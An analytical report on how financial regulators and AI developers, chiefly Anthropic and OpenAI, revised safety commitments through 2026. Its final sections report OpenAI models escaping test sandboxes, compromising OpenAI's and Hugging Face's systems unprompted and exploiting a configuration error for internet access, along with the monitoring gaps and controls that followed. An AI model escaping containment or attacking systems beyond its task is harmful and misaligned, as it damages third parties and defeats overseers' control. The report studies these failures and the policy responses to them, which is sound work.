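AIG had sold its aircraft leasing and mortgage insurance businesses and greatly reduced its debt, but customers could still withdraw large sums from their life insurance policies and annuities (contracts that pay a regular income). The council had feared that a rush of withdrawals would force AIG to sell assets at any price, and it kept the designation after its reviews in 2014 and 2015. FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* for the 2017 decision relied on "additional analyses" of how policyholders had behaved in the past, and concluded that a damaging sale was unlikely.

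FSOC's *Views of Financial Stability Oversight Council Members* records the members' disagreement. Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), argued that nothing about AIG's liquidity had improved and that the council had changed its assumptions. He noted that the past failures the council had studied involved much smaller insurers in milder conditions. Mark McWatters, who headed the credit union regulator, replied that the council had examined the question more deeply and that the new analysis was probably more accurate.

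Regulators should be free to correct a mistaken assumption, even if the firm hasn't changed. But as Gruenberg pointed out, small firms' failures in calm markets reveal little about how a very large one would fail in a crisis. The president and the council's membership had also changed since 2015, although Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) records that the Federal Reserve chair, an Obama appointee, voted for release. Gelzinis argued in *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake* (2017) that AIG still needed closer scrutiny.

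Several supporters stressed how much AIG had changed since its collapse. Its assets fell from $1,048 billion in 2007 to $498 billion in 2016. But they were down to $549 billion by the end of 2012, so about nine-tenths of the decline came before the council designated AIG. A reviewer should measure change from the date of the decision under review, because the original decision-makers had taken the earlier changes into account.

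The members also disagreed about what the review was for. Under the council's guidance, they were supposed to look for material changes since the previous review, but McWatters and others asked whether they would designate AIG if they were seeing it for the first time. Asking that lets a regulator correct an old mistake, but it also makes it easier for new members to reverse a decision they never liked. A drafter could allow a fresh look but require reviewers to name the original assumption they reject and publish the evidence against it.

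Members also disagreed about how many votes were needed. One of the ten voting members had stepped aside because of a conflict of interest. The chair ruled that six votes out of nine were enough, while Melvin Watt, who headed the housing finance regulator, argued that the law required seven out of ten. Drafters who require a two-thirds vote should specify whether the total includes members who can't take part.

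Prudential had grown, and FSOC acknowledged in its *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018) that some aspects of the company's business had "not changed materially" and that its structure remained complex. Prudential had less debt and more assets it could sell quickly, but the council also relied on new estimates of withdrawals and on New Jersey's stronger powers to supervise the whole group. The vote to end Prudential's designation was unanimous, according to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases ‘Too-Big-to-Fail’ Label on Prudential* (2018). One member agreed with the result but objected in FSOC's *Prudential Financial Inc Member Views* that the council had never checked the law's second standard, under which a firm's activities could be a threat even if the firm was healthy.

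### MetLife goes to court

MetLife sued the council, and a federal judge's opinion, *MetLife, Inc. v. Fin. Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), rescinded the designation. The council's guidance had called for it to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but the council had not done so for MetLife and denied that it had changed its approach. Judge Collyer wrote that an agency may change its interpretation of a law if it explains why. She also found it unreasonable to consider the benefits of designation without the costs.

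Lew objected that the ruling left MetLife with "even less oversight than before the financial crisis", according to Lincoln Daily News' *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious': U.S. judge*. The government appealed, but in January 2018, under a new administration, it joined MetLife in asking the appeals court to dismiss the case. No higher court decided whether the judge was right, and the ruling did not establish that MetLife was safe.

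A regulator that ignores its own written method may lose sound rules as well as unsound ones. The council was criticized for imposing a safeguard after changing how it measured risk without saying so, and a developer that drops a safeguard in the same way deserves the same criticism.

### Indexing and lighter supervision in 2026

Fixed dollar thresholds catch more banks as prices rise and the economy grows. On January 7, 2026, Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, suggested updating them in line with nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current prices. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculated that growth since the last update would raise the $100 billion threshold to about $142 billion, putting two banks, Synchrony and Flagstar, below it. In February, *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing (2026)* urged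 the agencies to adopt a formal indexing system. Bowman said in June that the Fed was reviewing its thresholds, and *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* estimated that six large banks might benefit.

The largest banks must hold extra capital based on a score for their importance, and in March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed changing the formula. PolicyRisk's *Fed Updates Risk Formulas for Mega-Banks* summarises the proposal as a one-time cut to part of the formula, by a factor of 1.2, followed by yearly adjustments based on average GDP growth over three years.

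The starting date matters as much here as it did for AIG. The factor of 1.2 reflects changes since late 2019. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, by the Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest banks, would adjust for all the growth since 2012, which is 91%. The average extra capital requirement, now 2.7%, would fall to 2.3% under the Fed's proposal and 1.7% under the trade group's.

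There is a good argument for indexing the thresholds if the rule is about a bank's importance to the economy, because a $100 billion bank matters less in a larger economy. But an automatic adjustment corrects only for growth, not for how much faster depositors can now withdraw their money, and a boom would raise the thresholds just when banks may be taking more risks. The argument also doesn't apply to AI models, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when larger ones exist.

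In August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also changed supervision, telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limiting how far back they can look (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Silicon Valley Bank offers some support for a narrower focus. It had 31 unresolved criticisms from supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, yet examiners issued no formal criticism of its interest-rate risk until November 2022. But many of the 31 criticisms concerned weak management, which also contributed to the bank's failure.

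About 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, up sharply since 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). But the Fed changed the rating system in that time, so the increase doesn't show that banks have improved. In June Barr, still a governor, warned that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could produce a credit "sugar high" and excessive risk-taking (reported in Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Barr*). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that these policies could hinder oversight of new risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

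### Exits for individual AI developers

An AI regulator could offer developers an exit like GE Capital's. Suppose a model falls under strict rules because it helps novices with biological weapons. The developer might train a new version without the relevant scientific papers and show that testers can't restore the ability with modest further training. The regulator could then lift the biological safeguards for that version and keep them for every other model. This would reward the developer for reducing the danger, whereas raising the general threshold would also free competitors that had done nothing to reduce it.

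The exit would need tighter conditions than GE Capital's. A company that has sold $272 billion of assets can't easily replace them, but an AI developer can add the missing papers to its next training run. The exemption should therefore cover only the model the regulator tested, and end if the developer changes that model in a way that could restore the ability.

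## How Anthropic has revised its scaling policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its scaling policy since September 2023. It keeps a changelog and usually gives a reason for each change, so outsiders can compare its past and current promises. The latest version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change | Nearest major release |
|---|---|---|---|
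| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests dropped | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | More insiders excluded from a security standard | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month |
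| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Automated-research threshold reworded | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust gains a role in outside reviews | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier that month |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons reworded | Claude Mythos 5, in June |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Automated-research threshold reworded again | Claude Opus 5, later that month |

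All but one of the eight revisions came within about a month of a major release. This timing is weak evidence of a link in 2026, when Anthropic released a new model roughly every two months and almost any date would have been that close to a release. A better test is whether a revision relaxed a requirement that the next model would otherwise have had to meet.

### Corrections after the first year

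*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that in its 2023 policy Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next safety level. Keeping that promise depended on knowing when a model had reached the level, so most of the early revisions concern thresholds and tests.

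Version 2.0 turned the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic had only to test further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. Anthropic cited no new evidence about the danger, only its judgment that ASL-3 was unnecessary at that level. Its tests represented that level with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

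The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a week later and could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. Even so, the policy change probably made little practical difference. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections seven months later because of biological risks. At that time, METR still estimated the best models' time horizons at only an hour or two.

With version 2.0, Anthropic also disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to leave the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale between the tested model and a dangerous one.

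In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule as well as its own practice. It lengthened the testing interval, clarified when it could replace a test, and accepted informal estimates in place of the sixfold margin. The margin is a good example of a rule whose reason eroded. It depended on developers being able to predict how dangerous abilities grow with scale, and Anthropic had found that its methods couldn't support confident predictions. That finding is much stronger evidence against the margin than missing a deadline by three days is against the deadline.

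### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, was the first model that Anthropic protected under ASL-3. The company had revised its scaling policy twice in the eight weeks before that.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) dropped the promise to define each level's tests in advance, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Anthropic's experience supports this, since its models were approaching the biological threshold well before they could automate research. But the old promise also required the company to plan for the next danger before it was under pressure to release a model, and that purpose didn't depend on how the abilities arrive.

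Anthropic did some of this planning in version 2.1. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and split the threshold for automated research in two. The safeguards remained vague. In 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had left ASL-4 and later levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

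The May revision concerned insiders, meaning employees and others with access to the company's systems. Version 2.1 had excused the company from defending model weights against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to any sophisticated insider and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers from automated research didn't generally depend on theft.

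Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying the ASL-3 standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had lowered the requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

The objection has some merit. Anthropic cited no assumption that had failed since March, when it published the stricter wording. Its argument about numbers is also incomplete, because although theft is less likely when there are few potential thieves, one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic may still be right that jailbreaks were the greater danger, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have failed the older standard. But this revision is the clearest case of Anthropic relaxing a requirement that was about to apply.

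### What version 3.0 replaced

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy rested on a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied a pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the more demanding industry recommendations "unilaterally".

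Anthropic originally expected the policy to work in four ways. Safeguards would become requirements for its own launches, rivals would copy them, crossing a threshold would persuade others of the danger, and governments would help with protections that no company could provide alone. Anthropic reported that the first two largely worked. For instance, it developed more accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and some rivals introduced similar ones. It listed three problems with the other two.

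| Assumption | What Anthropic reported | Change in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds would be clear | Models approached thresholds without definite evidence that they had crossed them | Arguments that a model is safe replace fixed lists of future safeguards |
| Governments would act as the dangers grew | Action was slow, especially at the US federal level | Anthropic plans to propose rules that become stricter as risk rises |
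| The safeguards would be achievable, with outside help if necessary | ASL-3 was affordable, but later levels might be impossible for one company | The most demanding safeguards become recommendations for the industry |

The evidence that thresholds were unclear is the strongest, because METR had the same difficulty when it assessed automated research. The evidence on governments is more mixed. Anthropic itself pointed to new laws in California, New York and the EU that require developers to publish safety frameworks, but these laws don't provide the help it would need against the most capable intelligence services.

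In 2024, before version 2.0 of the policy, RAND had already published its judgment that SL5 security for model weights was not yet possible. Anthropic later became less confident that governments would help in time. If the drafters had listed that help as an assumption the requirement depended on, they could have reopened the requirement sooner.

Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. That was the better choice, because loose definitions would have left the old promise looking intact while it protected fewer people. But the three failures don't show that a unilateral pause would be useless. Unclear thresholds could also be a reason to act earlier, and missing government help could be a reason to wait for it. The case against a unilateral pause depends on Anthropic's forecast that less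 careful developers would continue.

Version 3.0 introduced the regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these goals as public targets that it will grade itself against rather than hard commitments. It also says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. This is close to the distinction between revising a commitment because the reasons for it have eroded and revising it because it has become inconvenient.

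The jailbreak-finding goal that Anthropic met in October shows how the grading works. In February, Anthropic set a target date of January 1, 2027 and expressed moderate confidence in meeting it. It then compared its automated system with the results of bug bounties held between April 20 and September 11, declared success and moved the goal to an archive. The archive preserves the original wording, so readers can check that the target didn't change. If Anthropic had missed the date, the policy would have required it to say so in a Risk Report but would not have stopped it from releasing a model.

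### From "extreme emergency" to Appendix A

Every version of the policy has made some allowance for reckless rivals, as Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but the allowance has grown much wider.

The 2023 version said that Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a rogue state or similarly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would first consult governments, and would make its case public as far as possible.

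The 2024 and 2025 versions made it easier for Anthropic to reduce its safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might do so if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so endangered the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did reduce its safeguards, it would acknowledge the total risk, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate.

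Since February 2026, Appendix A has set out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which the company defines as those that cross its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
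| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

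The largest change is that Anthropic can now continue when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Appendix A requires it to delay only if it has evidence about them, whereas the 2023 wording required it to keep its safeguards in place unless it had evidence of a reckless rival. Anthropic accepts that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a situation applies.

The appendix also doesn't cover what is probably the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that situation, however dangerous its own model is. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and in April 2026 it clarified that it was free to do so, but "strongly consider" is not a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

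A drafter who shares Anthropic's worry about rivals could shift the burden of proof to the developer. The developer would delay by default, and could continue only after publishing evidence that a named competitor was close behind and less careful. This rule would be more burdensome when the evidence was hard to get, but the developer is better placed than the public to look for it.

### Defining automated research

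The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a trigger for something that has never happened. Anthropic added it in October 2024, fearing that AI could speed up its own development so much that no one could assess the dangers in time. Anthropic has since changed the definition four times.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | At a lower level, fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher; at a higher level, dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" |
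| February 2026 | Compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, as distinct from doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A doubling that plausibly owes much to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration, or models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers |

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level because it could not fully replace an entry-level researcher. But the company said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If a model crossed that level, Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It had already decided to publish such an analysis for each significantly stronger model, whether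 or not the model crossed the level.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the entry-level researcher as a threshold. The current policy covers the same danger in a separate category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which applies as soon as sabotage by a model is plausible. This change was reasonable because the safeguard no longer depended on a measurement nobody could make with confidence. It also meant Anthropic no longer had to declare that a model had crossed the old threshold, which it might soon have had to do.

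In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that "doubling" refers to how fast AI improves. The earlier wording could also have referred to how much researchers get done. The meaning Anthropic chose is harder to satisfy, because researchers who work twice as fast won't necessarily double the pace of progress, since research also needs computing power. Anthropic said on its website that the revision didn't significantly change the policy's substance, while the policy's changelog described "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

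In the current text, doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly multiple, because progress compounds. If better algorithms and more computing power together multiply a model's effective compute by nine in a normal year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81 in a year.

To meet the threshold under the July wording, current progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for much of the difference. Alternatively, the threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

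The July wording also excludes cases where the pace of progress stays the same. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace without AI's help, but AI's contribution kept it level. AI would then have doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met.

That follows from the threshold's purpose, which is to detect progress that feeds on itself, but it leaves out part of the danger. In the example, AI would account for half of all progress, and the people supervising it might already be losing track of the work. A second threshold, based on how much of the research humans still understand and check, would cover this. Anthropic has acknowledged that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

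Every revision in 2026 either made the threshold harder to cross or removed an easier one. The last took effect a week before July 15, and METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by that date. The direction and timing of the revisions are reasons to suspect that Anthropic was trying to avoid crossing it, but Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, when it could have waited for more evidence.

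### The determination of November 2026

The declaration appeared in Anthropic's prospectus, which had to describe the risks to investors as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph.

On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2, in its first amended prospectus (*S-1/A-1*), it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it declared that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

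The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. The company wrote in the system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. METR (2026) had tested an early version in September and also considered full automation unlikely, but found the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers.

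The two documents are compatible because the system card concerned one model, while the filing concerned the overall pace of progress and what Anthropic expected from future models. The policy lets the company act on an expected doubling, which is sensible because benchmark results reflect research done months earlier. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic had estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold and was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI.

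In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced by the system card and accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about automated research. Outsiders have little basis for settling the matter. The filing does not say which future models it refers to, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR has said that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. By November 12, Zinner had found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

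A declaration based on a forecast is useful only if it leads to earlier protection. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including from staff and from the models themselves;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
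- become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounties;
- report on all of this, subject to outside review.

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April and met the jailbreak goal in October, so the declaration added little to what it was already doing. On November 10, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

The recommendations for the industry go much further. A developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The year before, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covered. It now considers protection against them necessary at this threshold, but does not promise to achieve it alone.

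The wording also leaves a gap in the outside review requirement. A review is required when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. In November, Anthropic said the threshold had been crossed but did not name a model, so it could argue that the duty hadn't begun. If a general trend can cross a threshold, the resulting duties shouldn't depend on identifying a particular model.

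The determination fits Karnofsky's argument that companies resist findings with heavy consequences. Under version 2.2, a finding that a model dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required Anthropic to have security against theft by states, and it might have had to stop training until it did. By November 2026, the same finding required mostly research, record-keeping and reports. The lighter consequences may have made it easier for Anthropic to be candid, although the legal risk of misleading investors gave it another reason to disclose what it expected.

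### The November pause

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei listed this among the company's voluntary actions to support principles he wanted legislators to adopt.

News organisations described the announcement differently. Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described a delay in training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, specified that the company had put off pretraining, the main training run, by at least six weeks from November and that existing models would stay available. A pause in releases also holds back models the company has trained but not yet released, while a delay in pretraining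 affects only the next model.

Anthropic delayed its next Claude model to give itself time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights. According to Rojas, Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and that more than 100 technical employees would move from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Amodei's proposed legislation would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

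Anthropic did this under the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April, not because the policy required it. None of the plans for the automated-research threshold includes a pause. Appendix A would have required a delay if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, but the company has not claimed such a lead. Nor has it claimed that every competitor close to such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

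The delay weakens one argument for version 3.0. Anthropic had said that a developer that paused alone might let the least careful ones set the pace, yet nine months later it judged a six-week pause worthwhile without waiting for its rivals. As recently as October, Mowshowitz (2026) had taken the prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down on its own, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Six weeks may be too short to give rivals much of an advantage, so the argument could still hold for a longer pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem alarmed.

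A voluntary pause is also easier to end than one that a policy requires. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic will then need only to be satisfied with its own progress to resume, whereas the old policy would have required it to show that it met a stated standard.

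## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers have revised theirs

Anthropic gave up a promise it had come to regard as too strict. OpenAI had the opposite problem in 2026. Its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, was in force but did not stop its models from breaking out of a test and into another company's systems.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023. The framework scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the company planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. The summary describes the thresholds as too high and expresses hope that OpenAI will lower them.

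The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out in April 2025 with a log of the main changes.

| Change | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|
| Low and medium levels removed | They played no part in how the company applied the framework |
| Persuasion no longer tracked | It doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to a research list | Nobody can study them fully without classified information |
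| Long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to the research list | The company's account of how they could cause harm wasn't mature enough |
| Safeguards assessed one by one | Repeating capability tests on the protected model was a "flawed approach" |

Removing the lower levels left the rule for releases roughly unchanged, because the beta already allowed OpenAI to release only models that, with safeguards in place, scored medium or below. But under the beta, outsiders could see that a danger was growing when a score rose from low to medium, and the new version gives no such public warning below High.

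OpenAI also dropped the rule about doublings of compute. It explained that advances in reasoning could now produce new capabilities without as much training, which is a good reason to stop measuring progress by compute. But the replacement is weaker, because OpenAI tests models before deployment and tests them earlier in development only if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk.

In 2023 OpenAI told the UK's AI safety summit that persuasion was among the dangers it would track. Its 2025 framework dropped persuasion and covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI cited no evidence that models were less persuasive than it had feared, so it changed the policy's scope without showing that its reasons for tracking persuasion had eroded. There is still a decent argument for the change, because the effect of an influence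 campaign depends on who runs it and how many people see it, and tests before release reveal little about either. OpenAI now relies on restrictions on political campaigning and on investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Thirteen months later, California and EU rules led OpenAI to cover persuasion again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy those rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no capability levels for it, so no test result would trigger a safeguard. The framework also covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

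### OpenAI's competitor clause

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection. OpenAI must meet four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
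- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it can't find out what a rival is doing, whereas Anthropic's current clause leaves the company free to continue when it is uncertain about rivals.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but OpenAI could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI also does not promise to restore its safeguards if that developer improves, or to give notice before lowering them.

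Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends whether to release a model, considers other developers' models and safeguards when judging whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore change the outcome of an ordinary release decision without OpenAI having to acknowledge that it had lowered its standards. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its August and September 2026 announcements about its Astra model.

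### The Hugging Face break-in and Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and was relying on isolated computing environments, called sandboxes, to contain them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models escaped and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it.

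On August 7 OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in, had done so well in tests that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

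Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on those it considered most dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the model that escaped was not being monitored because the company had underestimated it.

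OpenAI now runs detectors on every token whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its earlier models, trains or takes tests with tools. If a serious alarm goes off and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI accepted an increase of about 20% in the computing cost of the monitored work because its reasons for monitoring less had failed.

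OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as its first Critical model and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also built a test modelled on the break-in. It gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

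These are large improvements, but a test based on the last incident may miss the next one. On September 20, OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models, this time until October 1. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This was the second time the isolation had failed, although the monitors caught the model.

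OpenAI described its safeguards on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes, the company said that it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use them outside the research environment, and another before public release. EconoTimes also reported that day that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments.

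### The missing new framework

OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to "codify these practices".

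OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. Its news page *Safety* lists none among the posts from October 7 to November 9, and in mid-November the company still rated its new GPT-6.2 models on the High and Critical levels of the 2025 version. By December 5, 109 days had passed since the August announcement, about as long as METR's time horizon takes to double.

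OpenAI changed its practices within weeks, which matters more for safety than the text of its framework does. But for now the new rules exist mainly in blog posts. The Safety Advisory Group reviews any change to the framework's text, but OpenAI has not said that it would also review changes to rules announced in posts.

### What OpenAI had assumed

The framework treated deployment as the main source of danger for any model below Critical. A High model needed security controls during development, but needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour only before large-scale internal deployment. Full safeguards during development were required only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not placed any model at that level when the break-in happened. The models escaped during a test, which isn't a large-scale deployment, so the framework required relatively few protections.

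OpenAI had also assumed that sandboxes would contain its models and that it could tell which runs needed watching. It saw part of this danger in its 2025 framework, warning that a model able to act alone for long periods and get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But the same version put long-range autonomy on the research list, where it had no capability threshold, so OpenAI had identified an assumption its framework depended on without specifying what would show that the assumption was failing.

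OpenAI tested the break-in again and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. Working protections had been switched off for the original tests, as they had on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

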